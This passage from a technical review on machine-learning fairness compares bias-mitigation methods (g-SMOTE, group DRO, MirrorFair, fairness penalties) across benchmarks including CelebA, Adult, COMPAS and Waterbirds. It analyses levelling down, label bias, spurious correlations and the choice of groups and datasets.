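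HSIC's first place is less secure than it appears from the number of experiments, because Ganesh and colleagues re-examined this benchmark with other training settings, and some of them removed its lead. Neither the benchmark nor Cruz and Hardt compared HSIC with group thresholds, since the benchmark left out group thresholds and Cruz and Hardt left out HSIC. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley proved that group thresholds are optimal for given positive rates, so HSIC probably would not beat them when the scores are accurate. HSIC's advantage is that it needs group labels only in training.

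### Levelling down on photographs

Overall accuracy and the gap between groups do not show which groups gained and which lost, even with a good reference line. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) looked at each group separately. They trained networks to recognize 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or a smile, in CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

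They compared seven existing fairness methods with their own method, g-SMOTE, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to create synthetic images by interpolating between several similar photographs with the same label. The plain version makes new images without regard to group, while the adaptive version makes them for whichever group currently has the worst results on held-out data.

The table shows changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training with the same setup, averaged over the 13 attributes. The last column gives the gap in true positive rates before and after.

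| Method | Accuracy, worse-served group | Accuracy, better-served group | Lower of the two true positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | −0.5 | −0.3 | +2.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Predicting group and label together | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| One classifier per group, shared encoder | −0.6 | −0.6 | +9.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −1.4 | −0.5 | −16.4 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
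| Balancing with GAN images | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Gap penalty | −2.3 | 0.0 | −9.0 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Fair Mixup | −5.1 | −3.4 | −28.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| g-SMOTE, plain | +0.2 | +0.1 | −3.0 | 12.5 → 15.1 |
| g-SMOTE, adaptive | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 12.5 → 14.3 |

All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. The gap penalty and Fair Mixup had the smallest gaps in true positive rates, but they achieved this by missing many more positives in both groups. A paper that reported only overall accuracy and this gap would have made the gap penalty look successful, because it shrank the gap by 70% while lowering overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

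In this table, the worse-served group lost more accuracy under five of the seven methods, which widened the accuracy gap. The abstract's statement that the best-performing groups lost more is not true of accuracy here. Some methods look better if the harm that matters is a missed positive. Weighting raised the lower true positive rate by 2.7 points and reduced the higher one by 4.9, which is redistribution rather than levelling down. Training one classifier per group raised both rates.

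Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting a group's error into label noise, bias (errors the model makes even with plenty of data) and variance (errors from fitting one particular training set). A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so noise and bias nearly vanish and the gap in error between two groups is approximately

$$|V_A - V_B|$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances. A penalty calculated on the training data cannot detect this difference, which is also why MinDiff failed in wide networks. But anything that damages the model in general moves it towards random or constant predictions, and those satisfy equalized odds.

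If variance is the problem, more varied data should help every group. Plain g-SMOTE tests this without using group labels, and it raised worst-group accuracy as much as the adaptive version did. In another comparison, RandAugment raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, adaptive g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.6%, and the two together raised it to 90.3%. Targeting did help when the researchers measured accuracy in the four cells formed by sex and label. With the full training data and a larger set of attributes, worst-cell accuracy was 61.7% under ordinary training, 61.8% with plain g-SMOTE and 68.1% with the adaptive version, but the adaptive version lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

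Gains of 0.2 points may be partly luck, because the researchers picked each model's stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on the same images they used for the published results. That choice favoured every method on this measure, so it cannot explain the losses.

### A different pattern on tabular data

Models for tabular data usually can't fit every training example, so a fairness method can reduce errors in one group by making more in another. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods with four kinds of model on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. They ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times.

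The true positive rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 55% of the combinations and fell in only 4%. For the advantaged group, it fell in 51% and rose in 7%. For example, reweighing raised the average rate from 60.5% to 66.1% in the disadvantaged group and lowered it from 70.4% to 64.6% in the advantaged group. The methods had the same effects on the training data, where the average error was 9%. This supports Zietlow and colleagues' explanation that levelling down depends on a near-perfect fit.

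Chen and colleagues call the pattern "zero-sum", which is only roughly accurate because, under Fair-SMOTE, the disadvantaged group gained 8.1 points on average and the other group lost 3.5. They also did not measure accuracy by group, so their results do not directly contradict those from CelebA. Reweighing also raised the disadvantaged group's false positive rate by 3.8 points. With these average changes, accuracy in that group rises only if more than about 41% of its members truly have the positive label. Only about 11% of women in the Adult data do, so changes of this size would make predictions for them less accurate overall, even though they would identify more of the high earners.

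They then tried to help one group without taking anything from the other. MirrorFair, one of the eight methods, combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a copy in which the sensitive attribute has been changed. The researchers applied it only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else, then compared the results with those from applying MirrorFair to everyone. The disadvantaged group's positive rate did not differ significantly in 31 of 32 cases, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. The advantaged group's positive rate was higher in 19 cases. But demographic parity was significantly worse in 16 cases and better in one, because the advantaged group still had the higher positive rate.

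### Parity or the worst-off group

Whether this last change is an improvement depends on what fairness is for. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that parity is the wrong goal when accurate predictions are valuable in themselves. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. Lowering the first figure to 80% satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses ten more of every hundred cancers in the first group and helps nobody. They add that such a policy fails to show equal concern for the people it affects and wastes an opportunity to help the disadvantaged group. NH-Fair's selection rule reflects a similar view, since it gives priority to models that help both groups.

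They propose minimum rates instead, such as a true positive rate of at least $k$ in every group:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g \ge k \quad \text{for all } g$$

With $k = 75\%$, the invented classifier would have to recognize 15 of group B's 20 positive cases, up from 12, while its predictions for group A could stay the same. The remaining gap of 5 points would be acceptable. Group B would have more false positives. Zietlow and colleagues similarly recommend judging a model by its error rate in the worst-served group and deploying it only if that rate is low enough.

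The case for parity is strongest when a prediction allocates something scarce. If a bank can make only 100 loans, each extra loan to one group means one fewer for another, so helping the disadvantaged group may require a loss for the advantaged one. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that don't help the disadvantaged group. Applying MirrorFair to one group avoided the conflict partly by making more positive predictions, which raised the overall positive rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 points from applying it to everyone. Comparisons between groups also matter in law. US employment guidelines treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact, however well the employer's predictions work for each group.

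Worst-group accuracy can also misidentify which group is worst off. In the invented example, group A has the lowest accuracy, but a qualified member of group B is less likely to get a loan. Using the lowest true positive rate instead would correct this, but a classifier that accepts everyone scores 100% on that measure, so the measure needs to be combined with a limit on false positives.

The best method depends on the criterion. Among the five CelebA models that share the 12.5-point starting gap, the gap penalty has the smallest gap in true positive rates, adaptive g-SMOTE has the highest worst-group accuracy, and ordinary training has the highest worst-group true positive rate.

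## How the kind of bias, the groups and the datasets change the result

The best method also depends on why a classifier performs worse for one group than another. The training data may contain too few members of that group, a feature may be misleading, the labels may be wrong more often for that group, or the features may be less informative about its members. Each cause needs a different fix, so a result from data with one cause may not hold for data with another.

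### Too few examples of a group

A clinic might detect an illness by an unusually high blood value, using a classifier that learns the normal value from healthy patients. The average of $n$ healthy patients has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between patients. The standard error is $0.03\sigma$ for 1,000 patients from group A and $0.32\sigma$ for 10 from group B. If both groups have the same normal value, the classifier can learn it from A's patients, and having few patients from B does no harm. If the normal values differ, ERM will mostly learn A's.

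If group B has only ten patients, giving it more weight moves the classifier towards B's average, but that average still comes from those ten. Interpolating between them, as SMOTE does, adds no information about other patients, and class balancing does not address the shortage. Augmenting photographs can do more because the developer adds knowledge that is not in the data, for example that a slightly rotated face keeps its label.

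Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of removing part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. In separate runs, they kept everyone and changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. None of the models had a fairness component. The table gives gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points. The last column gives the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other features.

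| Dataset and attribute | Unchanged | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | 80% of positives relabelled | Group revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 52 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 62 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 62 | 0.98 |
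| Census employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than 3 points. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasizes scarcity in training data. But a fifth of the women in Adult is still more than 2,000 people, so that result is weak evidence about groups with only a handful of members. On German credit, the same cut leaves about 30 young people, but the gap there varied by about 10 points from run to run, which could hide a real effect.

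### A misleading correlation

Balancing can remove a misleading correlation, but only if it uses the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows this with training sets built for the purpose. In one of its training sets, the label is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the misleading cue is a pacemaker. The cue matches the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, but is unrelated to the label in the test data.

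On data like the training set, a classifier that relied only on pacemakers would be 95% accurate for one sex and 80% for the other, so its developer would see a 15-point gap by sex. Class balancing and both kinds of sex balancing would leave the data unchanged, because the sexes, the labels and the four combinations of sex and label are already equal in number. Rotating the images wouldn't remove the pacemakers, just as it doesn't remove the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

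Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and label does break the overall correlation. It is not a complete repair, because the cue now agrees with the label for 73% of one sex and 36% of the other. Only balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and label makes the cue useless for both. If $p_c$ is the share of the weighted training data in combination $c$, the distance from the balanced test data is

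$$D = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8} \log\frac{1/8}{p_c}$$

This is 0.527 originally, 0.113 after balancing pacemaker and label, and 0 after balancing all eight. (The paper's formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, but its numbers match this version.)

### How the choice of groups decides the result

Alloula and colleagues created the same pattern in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. They trained group DRO and resampling with 15 ways of defining the groups, and DomainInd and CFair with 12, using three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on the unbiased test data for the attribute on which a developer would notice the gap (sex, in the X-ray example). Each figure is an average over the four datasets and, in every row but the first, over group DRO and resampling as well.

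| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Label only | 69.6 | 7.7 |
| Noticed attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Noticed attribute and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Misleading cue and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| The same, with noise in 50% of group labels | 74.1 | 5.6 |
| Misleading cue, noticed attribute and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |

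The same two methods beat ERM by 7 to 9 points with groups that include both the cue and the label. With groups based on the gap, they fall about one point behind ERM, which is well within the variation between runs. The table is therefore better evidence that the wrong groups don't help than that they do harm. Across all four methods, grouping by the noticed attribute was worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four, according to the paper. The text does not explain what happened in the other two. The largest drop in AUC was 14 points, for CFair on the digits.

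Alloula and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 between the distance $D$ and test performance. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the groupings have a distance of either 0.527 or less than 0.2. They mostly reflect how groupings that include the cue and the label differ from those that don't.

The setup imitates a real case. Researchers had tried and failed to close a gap between men and women in a chest X-ray classifier by resampling the sexes. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier had used as signs of disease. Balancing the test data for these objects removed the gap.

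Most benchmarks give a fairness-aware method the same attribute they use to measure the gap. If the method then fails to beat ERM or a general-purpose control, it may have been given the wrong groups. Alloula and colleagues think this partly explains null results such as those in *MEDFAIR*, but they did not rerun those benchmarks, and they used the same training settings for every method. The explanation also doesn't help a developer who has no labels for the real cause of the gap. In their experiments, that developer would have done about as well with ERM.

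### Several biases, some of them hidden

Real data may contain many misleading cues, and developers may know about only some of them. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) studied this problem in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, using a dataset they called Biased MNIST. Each image shows a handwritten digit among distracting shapes, with seven cues such as background colour, texture and the digit's position. Each cue takes the value typical of the digit in 70% of training images but in only 10% of test images, which is chance level.

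The study also used CelebA and GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The table gives accuracy averaged over cells for the first two datasets, and over common and rare answers for GQA. On Biased MNIST, methods that need group labels received one cue at a time, and their results were averaged.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
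| Cell reweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi, emphasizes examples the cue does not predict | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL, unlearns the cue | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM, seeks features that work in every group | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure, emphasizes hard examples | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

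On CelebA, which has one known cue and four cells, three of the methods with group labels beat ERM by about 7 or 8 points. On Biased MNIST, they all did worse than ERM. Reweighting, group DRO and RUBi relied less on the cue they had been given but still relied on the other six. The weights are probably also part of the problem, because for each digit the typical value of a cue is 21 times as common as any other value, so a few unusual images get most of the weight.

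Labelling more cues did not help. Labelling all seven creates at least ten million possible groups, while the original MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images. The same problem arose on GQA, where group DRO scored 46.9% and beat ERM with two groups, common and rare answers, but scored 19.4% with 133,328 groups.

Spectral decoupling is close to a general-purpose method, because its penalty uses no group labels and resembles ordinary regularization. It matched group DRO on CelebA and had the best result on GQA, though Shrestha and colleagues ran each method only once on those datasets. It did not help on Biased MNIST. The network's design also affected which cues it used. When the researchers added layers that encode position, the gap linked to the digit's position rose from at most 8.7 points to between 11.1 and 25.6.

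### Biased labels

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they affect testing as well as training. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 job applicants, 50 of them qualified. Recruiters recorded group A correctly but marked 20 qualified members of group B, all from one college, as unqualified. One classifier copies these records exactly, while another recognizes every qualified applicant.

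| Classifier | Tested against | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | Records | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the records | Truth | 90% | 40 | 0 |
| Recognizes the qualified | Records | 90% | 0 | 29 |
| Recognizes the qualified | Truth | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When tested against the records, the classifier that copies them looks perfectly accurate and satisfies equalized odds, while the better classifier looks less accurate and unfair. Generic augmentation produces more examples with the same wrong labels. Class balancing multiplies the odds of a positive label, but the recorded odds for these 20 people are zero, so it changes nothing. A penalty on equalized odds has no gap to reduce. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so a penalty on it has a 20-point gap to reduce, but it helps only if the groups really are equally qualified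 and the classifier accepts more of B instead of fewer of A. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions that data must meet if they came from a world with demographic parity and were changed only by label bias, which gives a partial check on that assumption.

Balancing can correct for labels that are wrong at random. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a process in which some true positives in one group, B, are labelled negative. If this happens to 60% of B's qualified members, each has a 40% chance of a positive label. A classifier that can infer the group rejects them all, because 40% is below the 50% threshold. Class balancing raises the 40% to 55%, so the classifier accepts them all. If 70% of B's qualified members are mislabelled, class balancing raises the chance from 30% to only 47%, and the classifier still rejects them. Balancing the labels within each group raises it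 to 71%, so the classifier accepts them.

In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, wrong labels did much more harm than a shortage of data on the disadvantaged group. In Adult, relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between men and women as much as removing every woman from the training data. Wrong labels generally widened the gap most where other features reveal a person's group, because the model can then confine its extra rejections to the disadvantaged group. In the census employment data and COMPAS, where other features are poor predictors of group, wrong labels also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group, so a small gap there doesn't mean that they did little damage.

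With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. Only one of these differences exceeded its standard deviation, so this is weak evidence for excluding a group. The result is still a reason to check a group's labels before using them to generate more examples.

A rare dataset with two sets of labels shows how the choice of test labels affects a comparison. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) trained models on people's guesses about how well 856 students would do at school, then tested them against both the guesses and the students' real results. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the real results. The dataset is small, and the real results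 may be biased too, but the reversal shows that a general-purpose method can beat a fairness-aware one on accuracy by reproducing biased labels more faithfully. Few studies could detect this, and according to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

### Label bias in image segmentation

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) could check their results against clean labels because they introduced most of the bias themselves. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, and the label is a mask drawn around it. The researchers shrank the masks of some women in CelebA photographs and left the men's unchanged. They measured the overlap between the model's mask and the correct one as the area they share divided by their combined area.

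When half of the women's masks were shrunk, the gap between men and women in overlap was 11.4 points measured against the biased masks and 5.5 against the clean ones. When 75% were shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 against the biased masks but rose to 17.0 against the clean ones. A developer without clean masks would have seen a slight improvement even though the true gap had about tripled.

They compared ERM to fairness penalties, to methods that make the groups' internal representations more alike, and to two general-purpose methods for noisy labels. Of those two, generalized cross-entropy gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, and bootstrapping blends the given labels with the model's own predictions. The second dataset contains images of cells annotated in two styles, and the third contains images of skin lesions, grouped into lighter and darker skin. Each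 entry below gives the overlap with the clean masks, then the gap.

| Method | Faces, 50% of women's masks shrunk | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 93.0 / 5.7 | 91.9 / 3.6 | 79.8 / 13.9 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 3.4 | 79.6 / 13.6 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 3.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
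| Generalized cross-entropy | 92.3 / 6.6 | 91.0 / 3.9 | 80.0 / 14.6 |
| Bootstrapping | 92.8 / 5.8 | 91.0 / 3.7 | 80.2 / 14.7 |
| Subgroup-conditioned decoder | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |
| The same, reference group chosen automatically | 93.7 / 4.2 | 92.5 / 3.2 | 87.4 / 6.2 |

On faces, none of the established methods narrowed the gap. On skin lesions, all of them reduced it by about 5 to 6 points, although Parikh and colleagues write that these methods fail under label corruption. The methods also lowered the average overlap, so part of that reduction was probably levelling down. The two methods that ignore groups came within about a point of the fairness penalties.

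The subgroup-conditioned decoder, the researchers' own method, learns how annotators draw masks for each group, then applies the style of one reference group to everyone. It did much better on faces and skin lesions because it targets the cause of the gap, but it needs a reference group with good labels. In the face experiment, the researchers created such a group by leaving the men's masks alone. If every group's labels are biased, the method reproduces the bias. The automatic version picks the group with the lower loss early in training, but that group's loss could be lower because its images are easier. The researchers did not test standard image augmentation or class balancing.

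Parikh and colleagues also looked for suspect labels without using clean ones, by counting pixels where a model's confident prediction differed from the mask. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with untouched masks to 15.0% with half of them shrunk, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The signal weakened when every woman's mask was shrunk, because the model had learned the smaller outline.

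### Features that predict less well for one group

Suppose the only available test gives the right answer for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and half of each group has the illness. The best classifier follows the test, so its accuracy is 20 points lower for B. More examples from B would make the estimate of that 70% more precise but wouldn't raise it. Generic augmentation adds no diagnostic information, and class balancing doesn't help because the classes are already balanced. A fairness-aware method can equalize the accuracies only by making A's predictions worse, for example by reversing a quarter of them at random, which lowers A's accuracy to 70%.

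Group B needs a second test that works for its members. If the data already include one, ERM may have given it too little weight because B is small, and group weights or a separate classifier for B can then help. The same gap can therefore be impossible to close with one set of features and easy to close with another. Medical images may present both situations, since a disease can look different in different populations.

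### Adult, COMPAS and other familiar datasets

Few experiments separate the effects of the kind of bias, the groups and the datasets, and many use the same data. Among the 324 publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 249 (77%) use Adult, so a peculiarity of that dataset can affect the results of about three quarters of them. COMPAS is used in 166 (51%) and German credit in 97 (30%). The average publication uses 2.7 datasets, and 70% of the publications apply their method to only one type of classifier.

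The Adult dataset classifies people by whether they earn more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues, cited in the survey, showed that both the fairness of models and the effects of mitigation methods depend on that threshold. If it were set at the median income, for instance, the two classes would be the same size and class balancing would do nothing. COMPAS takes its labels from crime records, which can be biased against Black Americans because police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods. A method that predicts those records accurately may therefore reproduce the bias.

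Some other popular datasets have little unfairness to remove. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, Han and colleagues trained ERM ten times on each dataset with different splits and seeds. The table gives some of the gaps in points, with standard deviations. Equalized odds here is the sum of two gaps.

| Dataset and attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Recommended for fairness research |
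|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Yes |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 29.0 ± 6.7 | Yes |
| Census income, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | Yes |
| German credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 | No |
| KDDCensus, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 | No |
| Census employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | No |
| Census mobility, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | No |

If a general-purpose method ties with a fairness-aware one on the mobility data, there may have been no gap to close. On German credit, noise could hide a large difference between the two methods. These dataset recommendations are open to question, though. Han and colleagues reject the employment data, where the demographic parity gap is tiny but the equalized-odds gap is large and very stable. The choice of groups also affects the size of the gap. On a census task about public health coverage, *ABCFair* found that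 the largest difference between any group's average predicted score and the overall average was 4.6% with two groups per attribute and 48% with combinations of attributes.

### Waterbirds and data about people

Debiasing methods look better on Waterbirds than on photographs of people. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, nine of the twelve debiasing methods beat ERM on Waterbirds in both accuracy and equalized odds. On the six datasets about people, methods beat ERM on both measures in only 10 of 71 comparisons, with AUC replacing accuracy for the two medical datasets. None of those 10 were on CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace. These counts ignore the variation between runs, but the contrast is large.

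Tan and colleagues suggest that misleading correlations may be easier to correct than the subtler disparities between social groups. The test data probably matter too. In Waterbirds, the background is strongly related to the type of bird in the training set but unrelated to it in the test set, so a method that ignores the background gains accuracy. Researchers usually take data about people from one collection and split it at random into training and test sets. Removing a cue that helps prediction then lowers accuracy, as Jones and colleagues proved for fair representations.

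Several comparisons with general-purpose controls use more realistic data. They include the tests of RandAugment on photographs of people, SWAD on medical images in *MEDFAIR*, and Mixup on census records of millions of people. These comparisons cover socially meaningful groups, but they still evaluate every method against the labels in the dataset. NH-Fair's datasets also combine several sources of bias, so Tan and colleagues did not attribute disparities to particular causes. Their results therefore don't show whether RandAugment would help equally with scarcity, misleading cues and weak features.
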